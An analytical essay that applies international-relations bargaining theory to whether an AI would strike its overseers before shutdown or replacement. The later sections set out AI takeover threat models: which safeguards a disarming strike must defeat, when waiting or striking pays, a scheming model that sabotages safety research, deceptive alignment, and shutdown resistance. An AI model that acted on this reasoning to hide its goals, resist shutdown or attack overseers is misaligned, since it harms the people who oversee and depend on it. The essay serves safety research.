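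Jervis argued that the dilemma is much weaker when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A peaceful state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its plans. When the weapons look the same, a peaceful state and an aggressor may buy identical forces. The danger is greatest when weapons look the same and attacking is easier than defending. If attacking is easier but states can tell the weapons apart, they get at least some warning, although a peaceful state may decide it needs offensive weapons too.

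The useful distinction among nuclear weapons is between those suited to striking first and those suited to striking back, though Schelling admitted that most fall somewhere between the two. Better accuracy makes the distinction harder to draw, because it lets a well-hidden submarine threaten silos as well as cities.

Jervis thought the strongest influence on the dilemma was how badly a state would suffer if it cooperated and its rival didn't. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances in Europe because it was an island and would have time to act once an aggressor emerged. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and felt it had to intervene early, which made it a threat to them. A proposal in the 1970s would have guaranteed white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. It was meant to make them more likely to stay, because nobody would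 need to rush to leave before everyone else.

### When the spiral breaks

The main objection to theories of mutual fear is that governments can do a great deal to prevent it. They can build weapons that survive an attack, talk to each other, and show restraint, though each of these can work only under certain conditions.

The most reliable remedy is for both sides to be able to retaliate after a first strike, and to know that they both can. If only one side can, it may be more tempted to attack. In a separate paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that peace becomes harder to sustain when only one country acquires them, because its rival can no longer retaliate as effectively. Schelling likewise argued that if the United States didn't intend to strike first, it should perhaps be glad for the Soviet Union to have missile submarines that the US Navy couldn't find.

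Safe weapons also give a government time to see what the other side does. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) compared a game in which both sides choose at once with one in which the second side sees roughly what the first has done. If the first side has little reason to distrust the second and misreadings are rare enough, mutual attack is no longer a stable outcome in the second game. The first side can show that it is peaceful by not attacking, and the second can respond in kind. But the model assumes that a side attacked first can fight back as well as if both had attacked together, so it doesn't cover a strike that destroys the victim's forces.

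Talking is enough when the two sides already know that neither wants war. Avoiding war by talking is harder when intentions are private, because a hawk can send friendly messages too. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still help if hawks are rare. In their example, the leaders most averse to war send a friendly message and wait if they get one back. Hawks also send a friendly message, but attack anyway. Leaders in the middle send a tough message, because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. Since the tough message separates these leaders from the most peaceful ones, their fear no longer spreads to the peaceful leaders. Two peaceful leaders can then trust each other's friendly messages, though each runs the risk that the other is a hawk.

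A binding treaty would be safer, and Fearon has argued that because war harms both sides, there is usually some settlement they both prefer to war. Without a treaty, a government can refuse to mobilise its forces. This is more convincing than a promise, because a government that hasn't mobilised can't attack. But refusing is risky and makes sense only if hawks are rare enough, and it makes mobilisation look more hostile. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two leaders who want only security may both mobilise as a precaution, take each other's mobilisation as a sign of hostility, and attack.

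Researchers disagree about how often two states that only want security end up at war. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that such wars are probably a small share of all wars, especially when information is good. In his model, states that want peace can often reassure each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. If a government does not know that its rival has misread a peaceful action as hostile, it may mistake the rival's harsh response for unprovoked aggression. Such conflicts can remain fairly common even when misreadings are very rare. But if both sides can see that a misreading has happened, two peaceful governments eventually learn to trust each other.

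Reassurance in a crisis therefore depends on evidence that the other side can check. Schelling used an example from the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, in which meteors on a radar screen cause Soviet bombers to take off for the United States. American bombers take off in response, and when the two fleets notice each other over the Arctic, each side concludes that a real attack has begun. Both governments would want to recall their bombers, but neither could safely do so without seeing the other's turn back as well. An inspection system designed to catch cheating might not help, because each side would need to prove its own innocence. Schelling thought that a bomber fleet might deliberately show itself on the enemy's radar if the enemy did the same. The two governments would have to work out the arrangements before a crisis, because once it began they would have a few hours at most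 to agree.

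## How large must a first-strike advantage be to cause war?

Two governments that no longer fear a surprise attack may still have a dispute, such as one over a border. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments would ever settle such a dispute by force. Even the winner of a war loses lives, money and property. If both sides could foresee roughly how the war would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid these losses. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred to fighting, not just that a government had something to gain.

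### The bargaining range

Suppose two people have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each, so neither should accept less. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

The same reasoning works for any odds and costs. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1, let side A win a war with probability p, and let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war, measured as shares of what is in dispute. A expects p − cA from fighting, so it will accept any larger share. B expects 1 − p − cB, so it will let A have any share smaller than p + cB. The bargaining range is the set of shares between these two limits:

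p − cA to p + cB

The bargaining range has width cA + cB, the sum of the two sides' costs of war. As long as war costs anything, some peaceful settlement is better for both sides, however unequal they are. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), apply this to a case where side B is certain to lose. B would give up everything to avoid war, but A would accept a little less because conquest is costly. B may therefore keep something simply because it can impose those costs on A.

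The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide whatever they disagree about. Some things are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute about which prince would take it. Fearon replied that governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds that two governments could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war, and save the cost of fighting. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts, but a government that lost a lottery might refuse to accept the result.

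### Adding a first-strike advantage

Now suppose that the odds depend on who attacks first. A wins with probability pf if it attacks first and ps if B does. A can always choose to attack, so it will not keep to a settlement that gives it less than pf − cA. B can also attack first, and would then win with probability 1 − ps, so it will not let A have more than ps + cB. The peaceful shares now run from:

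pf − cA to ps + cB

A first-strike advantage is large enough to cause war by itself when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting (pf − ps > cA + cB), because no share then satisfies both sides.

The table compares two wars. In the first, A has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first (pf = 0.6) and a 40% chance if B does (ps = 0.4), a difference of 20 percentage points. In the second, A has a 50% chance whoever attacks first.

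| Chance that A wins | Cost to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 either way | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 first, 0.4 second | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 either way | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 first, 0.4 second | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

In the last row, an equal split would give each side 0.5. If both attacked at once, with even odds, each would expect only 0.45. But if only one side attacks, it expects 0.55 and the other expects 0.35. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

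Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Many people cooperate because they can punish a cheat the next time they meet, but a gunslinger who is killed has no chance to retaliate.

Powell pointed out that in this case both sides still prefer some settlements, such as an equal split, to war. But there is no longer any settlement that both sides would keep if nobody enforced it. Fearon called the set of such settlements the "de facto" bargaining range.

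In Schelling's problem of mutual fear, by contrast, a side that expects peace would rather wait. Fearon thought the two sides could easily solve that problem by talking if neither wanted war, but talking can't help the gunslingers because they already understand each other perfectly.

Only an advantage that changes the odds of winning can close the bargaining range in this way. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the range narrows but never disappears. New weapons might also make total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely. Fearon noted that this could make war less attractive to both sides, because governments care strongly about survival.

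One side can be much stronger than the other without having a first-strike advantage. If A would win 90% of the time whoever attacked first, pf and ps would be equal, and a peaceful settlement would favour A. If war would cost each side 0.15 of the value of the dispute, A would insist on at least 0.75 of that value, and B would do better to agree than to fight. But if each side could carry out a splendid first strike, pf would be close to 1 and ps close to 0, and peace would hold only if the two sides' costs of attacking added up to nearly the whole value of the dispute. Weapons that survive an attack narrow the gap between pf and ps and raise the attacker's costs.

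### Why smaller advantages still matter

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. If they had eliminated the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, neither side would have a reason to wait for a crisis before attacking. In July 1914, European leaders apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. They began to worry about the military advantage of moving first only late in the crisis, and they weighed it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor.

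He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range and makes other causes of war more dangerous. One such cause is overconfidence. In the table's second row, A will accept 0.45 and B will let it have up to 0.55. If A overestimates its chance of winning by 15 percentage points, it will insist on at least 0.60, and no deal is possible. The same mistake would not prevent a deal in the first row, where A would insist on 0.50 and B would let it have up to 0.65.

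Governments could in principle correct such mistakes by showing each other their forces, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can take the other's word. A government that relies on surprise can't prove its strength without giving the surprise away. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army. Japan was willing to compromise, but explaining how it planned to win might have made it less likely to win.

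Slantchev described a similar choice that China faced in 1950, when it wanted to keep American troops out of North Korea. Showing Washington its army might have persuaded the Americans to stop, but it would also have exposed Chinese soldiers to American air power. China instead moved more than 300,000 men into North Korea in secret, marching at night. They dealt the unprepared Americans a serious blow, but they couldn't deter the Americans, who didn't know they were there. So besides leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept, a first-strike advantage can give both sides a reason to hide the information they would need to find one.

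### Prevention and promises about the future

A government may also attack because it expects to become weaker, even if striking first brings no advantage. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon also thought preventive motives were more common than preemptive ones.

However, an expected decline doesn't explain war by itself. The rising side doesn't want to fight while it is still weak, so it should be willing to promise the other side good terms for years. But nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the settlement to war, but one can't be trusted to honour it.

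This means the declining side may fear having to accept worse and worse terms in peacetime, even if it never expects an attack. Fearon's example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it could have used its control of oil to demand concessions from the United States, though it would not have invaded. In 1914, Russian leaders might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that they would not push too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had a strong incentive to break that promise. Fearon didn't think this problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But it made them more willing to risk war if Russia didn't.

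A two-period model from Slantchev's notes, with numbers invented for this example, shows how this works. A and B must divide something worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A has a 75% chance of winning a war this year but only a 35% chance next year. The winner of a war takes everything in both years, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting.

If A fights now, it expects 75% of 2, minus 0.05, or 1.45. If it waits, B can give it at most this year's entire benefit of 1. Next year B will give A at most 0.40, because B would do better by fighting than by giving up more. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.40 to A, so A attacks. B would promise A half of next year's benefit to avoid the war, but A knows that B would not keep its word.

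If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, fighting now is worth 1.35 to A and waiting is worth up to 1.50. A peaceful deal is then possible even though the shift in power is the same.

### How large and how fast a shift?

Powell gave a general condition for when such deals fail. It compares the rising side's gain in power with the surplus, meaning everything the two sides would save by not fighting. War follows if:

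rising side's gain from fighting next period instead of now > surplus from peace now

In the two-year example with costs of 0.05 each, B expects 0.45 from fighting this year and 0.60 from fighting next year, a gain of 0.15. The surplus is the two sides' combined costs, 0.10. Because the gain is larger than the surplus, no promise that B would keep is enough to satisfy A. When costs are 0.15 each, the surplus rises to 0.30 and the gain no longer exceeds it. Powell's full version also gives future benefits somewhat less weight than present ones. Powell (2004) had already found the same problem behind models of coups and civil wars.

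The speed of the shift matters because a rising side that is still fairly weak next year will have to offer good terms then. If the example is extended to a third year and war costs each side 0.15, fighting at once is worth 2.10 to A. If A's chance of winning drops straight from 75% to 35% and stays there, waiting is worth at most 1.85, so A attacks. If it drops to 55% in the second year and 35% in the third, waiting is worth up to 2.25. A's chance of winning falls by the same total in both cases, but war is unavoidable only when it falls all at once.

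Better information would not prevent this kind of war, because both sides already agree about who will be stronger and when. In some cases, learning more about an opponent makes war more likely. In the late 1930s Britain made concessions to Germany partly because it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. Powell argued that Britain went to war as it became surer of Hitler's demands and decided that it was unwilling to meet them.

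Powell's condition also applies to first strikes. A government that negotiates when it could attack gives its opponent a chance to attack first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explained that this amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40% as soon as it lets B attack first.

If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, the same formula applies to both kinds of war. Let d be the fraction of the disputed benefits that fighting destroys. War follows if:

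shift in the odds × (1 − d) > d

For preemption, the shift is pf − ps, and for prevention, it is the expected fall in the declining side's chance of winning. A shift of 20 percentage points causes war only if fighting destroys less than a sixth of what is in dispute. If fighting destroys half or more, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat isn't large enough. This is a strong reason to expect peace between countries that can both retaliate after a nuclear attack. It is a much weaker reason if one of them could carry out a splendid first strike, because the formula assumes that the attacker can't escape the destruction.

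The models so far also assume that peace costs nothing, but governments may have to spend heavily on deterrence for as long as the threat lasts. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that bearing this cost indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He thought the United States might then have a duty to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. Powell used the letter to show that, to stop paying for deterrence, a government might attack a rival it could deter.

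### Today's first move and tomorrow's balance

Preemption is motivated by the advantage of striking first, while prevention is motivated by an expected shift in power. Two equal rivals whose strength isn't changing can face a purely preemptive problem. Both have a reason to attack first, and that reason persists unless their weapons change. A purely preventive problem can arise even when striking first brings no advantage. In that case, only the declining side wants to fight soon, and the rising side wants to delay the war.

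Concessions can help avert a preventive war, but not a war caused by a first-strike advantage so large that no settlement satisfies both sides. In the table's last row, giving A the 0.55 it wants would leave B with 0.45, and B could expect 0.55 by attacking. The two sides have to make their forces harder to destroy or find someone to enforce the peace. When the danger is preventive war, the rising side can sometimes concede enough now to make waiting worthwhile for the declining side. It can also hand over some of its new power. European states that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which Fearon interpreted as a way to avoid a preventive attack.

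A concession can also create the shift in power that a government fears. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. In later work, Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to war if the sides can make them in small enough steps. Powell calculated that if fighting destroys 20% of the benefits, a single concession would have to change the probability of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

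## Would an AI ahead in one domain gain by striking before shutdown?

For an AI, a shutdown is an extreme power shift. Any chance it has of getting its way falls to zero once its overseers switch it off, a faster decline than any government expected in 1914. In Powell's terms, this looks like a strong motive to attack first, though the AI gains only if the attack would prevent the shutdown.

### What the strike would have to achieve

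To disarm people in a splendid first strike, an AI would have to leave them unable to switch it off or recover from the attack for as long as it wanted to run. They could have no way to cut the power to its data centres, isolate its networks, restore their own systems from backups or rebuild what it had destroyed. A week-long national blackout would cause great harm but would not achieve this, because engineers would restore the power and investigators would look for the cause. The AI would then face overseers who no longer doubted that it was hostile.

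The arithmetic is the same as for missile silos. Suppose people have 100 independent means of recovery, and an AI's attack has a 99% chance of disabling each one. The chance that it disables all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the AI would lose more often than it won. To have a 90% chance of success, it would need about a 99.9% chance of disabling each one.

Correlated failures help the attacker here because the shared flaws are in the safeguards. If the 100 safeguards fall into ten groups, and those in each group rely on the same software, one flaw can disable ten of them. The chance of total success rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. If all 100 depend on one network, it is 99%. In an attack on silos, by contrast, a fault common to many warheads would save the defender.

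A lead in one domain leaves other means of recovery intact. Suppose the AI is so good at cyberattack that it is certain to defeat the 90 of the 100 safeguards that run through computers. The other ten are physical, such as technicians who can open a circuit breaker by hand, and the AI has an even chance against each. Its chance of defeating all ten is about 0.1%, and getting better at cyberattack would not raise it.

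However, the AI might not have to defeat the safeguards one by one. Like Wohlstetter's retaliatory force, people trying to recover have to complete several steps. They must notice the attack, work out what is behind it, decide what to do and reach the right equipment. Blocking one of these steps could make many safeguards useless at once.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. Identifying who was behind the attack was one of the participants' main needs. A week of confusion would help an attacker, but the officials in this scenario could still meet and respond. We can't learn from the exercise whether a real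 government could, because its designers wrote the scenario.

People may also hesitate to use a safeguard that works. According to an article in Vox, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and a rogue system could copy itself to other servers. Stopping it might then mean switching off large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines that option and two other last resorts: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area, and specialised AI tools. Hidden copies would improve an AI's chances in a conflict, but they would also give it less reason to strike early, because no single shutdown would eliminate it.

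Defenders can prepare too. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Defending against an AI that leads in only one domain is easier, since defenders can put some of their safeguards outside that domain.

### What large-scale harm would require

Vermeer also led RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which considered a more extreme outcome than losing the ability to shut an AI down. He explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. The team studied nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it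 would try.

The team concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Killing 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

According to Vermeer's team, an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep working without human support after society began to collapse. The team thought the attempt would fail if any one of these conditions were missing.

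A disarming strike requires less than this. The AI doesn't have to want extinction, and survivors who can't reach it don't threaten it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* similarly argued, in reply to the report, that if people permanently lost control, the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans and no need to hurry.

This seems right about the AI's aim, but it makes independence from people more important. An AI that had just disarmed humanity would still need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, all of which people currently supply. It would need either machines that could do this work or enough control over people to make them do it. A lead in cyberattack provides neither, so a strike by such an AI would more likely cause great harm and be followed by a shutdown. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe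 out humanity* (2025) reports that an AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own could still cause considerable devastation if it had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

### Saklakov's model of the choice

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, modelled an AI that cares only about its own task and must decide whether to seize control from its human overseers. The AI receives a reward r for each time step it runs. It values a reward one step from now at γ times the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient AI. While the overseers remain in control, they shut the AI down with probability p in each step, and it then receives no further reward.

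The AI can also strike. This costs it C, plus the reward for that step, but afterwards it runs forever with no risk of shutdown. Its two options are worth:

never striking: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

striking now: γr / (1 − γ) − C

If an AI receives a reward of 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step, never striking is worth 50.25 and striking is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of striking. The AI therefore gains by striking if C is below 48.75 steps of reward. This threshold is high because a 1% risk of shutdown reduces the value of later rewards about as much as discounting does, so adding that risk roughly halves the value of the AI's future rewards.

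A less patient AI would pay much less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, the critical cost is about 3.74 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would not strike even if it faced a 50% risk and the strike were free, because it would lose a step's reward to protect a future it hardly values. When a strike costs nothing, the condition for striking simplifies to:

γ > 1 / (1 + √p)

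At a 1% risk, this means a discount factor above about 0.91. Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently patient AI with no regard for people would strike even if the risk of shutdown were tiny, and then models overseers who expect this.

This conclusion depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that a takeover always succeeds, which amounts to giving the AI a decisive strategic advantage. An AI ahead in only one domain doesn't have that. The second is that the AI gets no stronger by waiting. If a strike is worthwhile at all in this model, it is worthwhile immediately, so the model can't represent an AI that waits for a better time to strike. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that an AI with growing capabilities would need a more complex analysis.

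### If the strike might fail and the AI is growing stronger

The figures in this part extend Saklakov's model with invented numbers. The discount factor is still 0.99, and striking does not itself reduce the AI's payoff, but the strike may fail. If it fails, the overseers shut the AI down and it gets nothing more.

In Saklakov's main example, where the risk of shutdown is 1%, a certain victory is worth 99 steps of reward and never striking is worth 50.25. A strike with a 50% chance of success is worth half of 99, or 49.5, so the AI would not strike even if it had to give up no reward to do so. With a 90% chance of success, it would give up at most 38.85 steps to strike, down from 48.75 when victory is certain.

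Now suppose the AI's chance of success is 50% today and will be 90% in 20 steps. It can strike now, strike in 20 steps, or never strike.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Never strike | Strike now | Wait 20 steps, then strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.25 | 49.5 | 76.2 |
| 3% | 25.2 | 49.5 | 53.6 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 49.5 | 38.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 49.5 | 5.6 |

At a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the AI can expect about 16.6 from the steps it runs while waiting. The later strike would be worth 89.1 if the AI were certain to reach it and didn't discount the future. The risk of shutdown and the discounting reduce that to 59.6, so waiting is worth about 76 in total. At a 20% risk per step, the AI has about a 1% chance of surviving for 20 steps, so the better odds later are worth almost nothing to it.

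In this example, a growing AI switches from waiting to striking when the risk of shutdown reaches about 3.5% per step, which amounts to roughly a 50% chance of being shut down before the 20 steps are over. Above that level, it has a use-it-or-lose-it incentive and will take a gamble that it would reject if the risk were lower.

An AI that faces a 1% risk of shutdown is willing to wait, but it still plans to strike, and its strike is much more likely to succeed. Overseers who reassure such an AI gain time, but they are safer in the end only if they use that time to strengthen their defences or find out what the AI wants.

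The result also reverses if the AI's lead is fading. Suppose its chance of success is 90% now but will be 50% in 20 steps, because the defenders are fixing the weaknesses it could exploit. At a 1% risk of shutdown, striking now is worth 89.1, while waiting and never striking are each worth about 50. The AI therefore has a preventive motive to strike at once, like Germany's in 1914, even though nobody is about to switch it off.

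It is hard to say which case is more realistic. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps. But much of that growth may come in new models. A model already in use might gain from better tools or wider access, but those defending against it would be improving too, perhaps with help from its successors.

### Replacement by a successor

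An AI may therefore face a deadline even if nobody suspects it of anything. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates this with a fictional model called CoCo-Q, which has automated software engineering at a leading AI company by March 2028. It would like to take power but knows it has no realistic chance. It mostly does its work but occasionally sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals. It finds security flaws in its data centre, but none useful enough to justify the risk of being caught. In December the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which can carry out AI research without people and has goals of its own. That deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover.

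Redwood Research calls a misaligned AI "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control over the future. Being replaced matters to such an AI only if its successor won't pursue its goals. If CoCo-Q and its successor CoCo-R both wanted the world to contain more of the same thing, CoCo-Q would lose little by being switched off. An AI that cared about its own survival would lose everything, even if its successor were selfish in the same way.

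Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could count on its successor. If training produces goals roughly at random from a wide range, two misaligned models are unlikely to share them, and developers could make this even less likely by changing the training data. A successor might reward its predecessor for helping it to power, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists. The early AI could also try to influence the successor's training, but it would have to align the successor with its own values in secret, possibly without being sure what those values are, after the company had failed to align a model while working openly.

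An AI could also try to escape instead of striking. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which an AI decides that designing its own successor is too risky and tries to survive by fleeing. Escaping demands much less than a disarming strike, because the AI has to hide from people but doesn't have to defeat them. It can still go wrong, as it does in the scenario when the developers find out, employees alert the public, and some commentators declare that humanity is at war with the AI.

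The timing of a strike depends on whether the AI knows when it will be replaced. Suppose its chance of success starts at 50% and rises by two percentage points per step, and it expects to be replaced after ten steps and faces no other risk of shutdown. Doing nothing is worth 9.6, striking at once is worth 49.5, and waiting until the last step, when its chance of success is 68%, is worth about 70. An AI whose chance of success is rising therefore has a reason to wait until just before a known replacement date, but to act sooner if shutdown could come at any moment.

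An AI with only a 1% chance of success has much less to gain from striking. On its last step, it would be giving up a reward of 1 for a gamble worth 0.99, so it does slightly better by finishing its work. But if its discount factor were 0.999 instead of 0.99, the same gamble would be worth almost 10. A very patient AI that is about to be shut down may therefore attempt a nearly hopeless strike, because it would give up only its last reward.

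### The case for patience or trade

Arguments about AI takeover often assume that the AI will be patient. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) summarises the usual version, in which an AI with long-term or far-reaching goals hides them until it can pursue them without human interference. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Waiting makes sense for an AI that expects to become much stronger and sees little risk of shutdown in the meantime. It makes less sense for CoCo-Q, which will probably be replaced before the opportunity comes.

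Such an AI may do better by trading with people than by striking. Under Redwood Research's proposal, a company would offer it compensation for revealing that it is misaligned, no longer sabotaging safety research, and reporting the security flaws it knows about. The company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal.

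Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a similar argument about stronger systems. An AI that could try to seize power but wasn't sure it would succeed might cooperate if it had the option, but without that option it could only submit or fight.

How much people would have to offer depends on what the AI values. Suppose it wants as many resources as possible and values each additional unit as much as the last. An AI with a 1% chance of taking all resources should accept a promise of 2% of them if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep their word. An AI with a 50% chance would need a promise of more than half, even if it trusted people completely.

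A much smaller offer would be enough if the AI's goals take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might care about its own well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare. If a modest offer would satisfy the AI as fully as victory, it only has to compare the chance that the promise will be kept with its chance of winning. If it thinks the promise is 60% likely to be kept, it should prefer the deal to a strike with a 50% chance of success.

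Redwood Research considers credible commitment the main obstacle. Courts can't enforce a contract for an AI that isn't a legal person, which is one reason for using a foundation. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for the company. If the AI admits that it is misaligned, the company can use the admission against it, while the AI will by default forget the conversation. Companies could build a reputation for keeping their promises by paying immediately for help they can check right away. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a follow-up, focuses on deals that developers, safety researchers or independent funders could arrange themselves, because it expects little political support.

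The AI also has a commitment problem if its chance of success is about to rise, say from 50% to 90%. Redwood Research argues that a deal gives the AI a stake in a future where people remain in control. This is convincing for a weak AI that expects to be replaced, but an AI that will soon be able to win would need an enormous stake unless its wants were modest. Deals are therefore most promising with the AIs least able to strike first, though these AIs may still help people prevent a first strike by a successor.

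### What the AI would have to value

A strike before shutdown makes sense only if the AI wants something that shutdown would prevent, and wants it strongly enough to outweigh any concern it has for people. Saklakov argues that almost all reward functions would lead an AI to avoid shutdown, citing mathematical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) criticises a later result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that builds on Turner's work. Their proof starts with any set of rewards that makes shutting down the AI's best choice. It then swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other state that the AI could keep returning to. If the AI is patient enough, it now does better by staying on. So if training is equally likely to produce either set of rewards, the AI has at most an even chance of accepting shutdown in a new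 situation. The chance falls as the number of such states grows.

Thorstad objects that training doesn't choose at random among all the goals that fit its examples. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one. This is a strong objection to predicting what an AI will want by counting possible goals. It leaves open whether training will produce good goals, which depends on how models generalise. Tests in which some current models resisted shutdown are more direct evidence on that question than the theorem.

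He also points out that an AI may have many goals at once. Staying on may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, and a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. A shutdown request may also change what the AI believes, since it is evidence that people have seen a danger the AI missed. An AI that cared about that danger might then prefer to stop.

This reply is weak against an AI that doesn't care about the harm people are warning it about, but it shows how much of the argument for a first strike depends on assuming such an AI. Saklakov's result that an aligned AI never attacks also depends on what is assumed about the AI. Saklakov represents alignment as a penalty for confrontation that is larger than any possible gain, so the AI's restraint follows from the definition.

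An AI might also care about people to some extent. In Saklakov's main example, an aversion to harming people worth 50 steps of reward would be enough to prevent a strike, even one certain to succeed. But the more an AI cared about the distant future, the stronger this aversion would have to be. With a discount factor of 0.999, the minimum needed to prevent such a strike would rise from 48.75 steps of reward to about 908.

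Some researchers are trying to train AI systems to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. In his illustration, a game lasts two steps, but an agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it can then collect more coins. Cullen's method instead trains an agent to have no preference between short and long games. The agent chooses between them at random and collects as many coins as it can in either.

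Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up whatever it could have achieved by running longer, and that this loss can be arbitrarily large. He thinks developers should know more about how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown before they accept that loss. Because the agent doesn't mind when it is switched off, it has no reason to attack to keep running, but it might still attack if that would get it more coins in the time it has.

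## Could an AI and its overseers attack out of mutual fear?

In Saklakov's formula for an AI facing shutdown, the overseers are a fixed risk. In reality, the AI and its overseers would each try to predict what the other was going to do, and each might attack because it expected the other to. Two published models of this situation both predict conflict, but for different reasons, and whether reassurance could prevent it depends on the reason.

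### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat people and misaligned AIs as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that any attack is all-out, because a partly defeated opponent could regroup and hit back. The table gives people's payoff first.

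| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Mutual attack is therefore the only stable outcome, although both sides would prefer mutual peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

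Salib and Goldstein argue that people could gain commercially by attacking an AI even if it was going to leave them alone. The company that built the AI owns it, and an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The company would keep the profit from replacing it, but the AI might retaliate against anyone it expected to side with the company, possibly all of humanity, so the company has too little reason to be careful. The AI has a similar motive to attack, since people are using computing power that it could use for its own goals.

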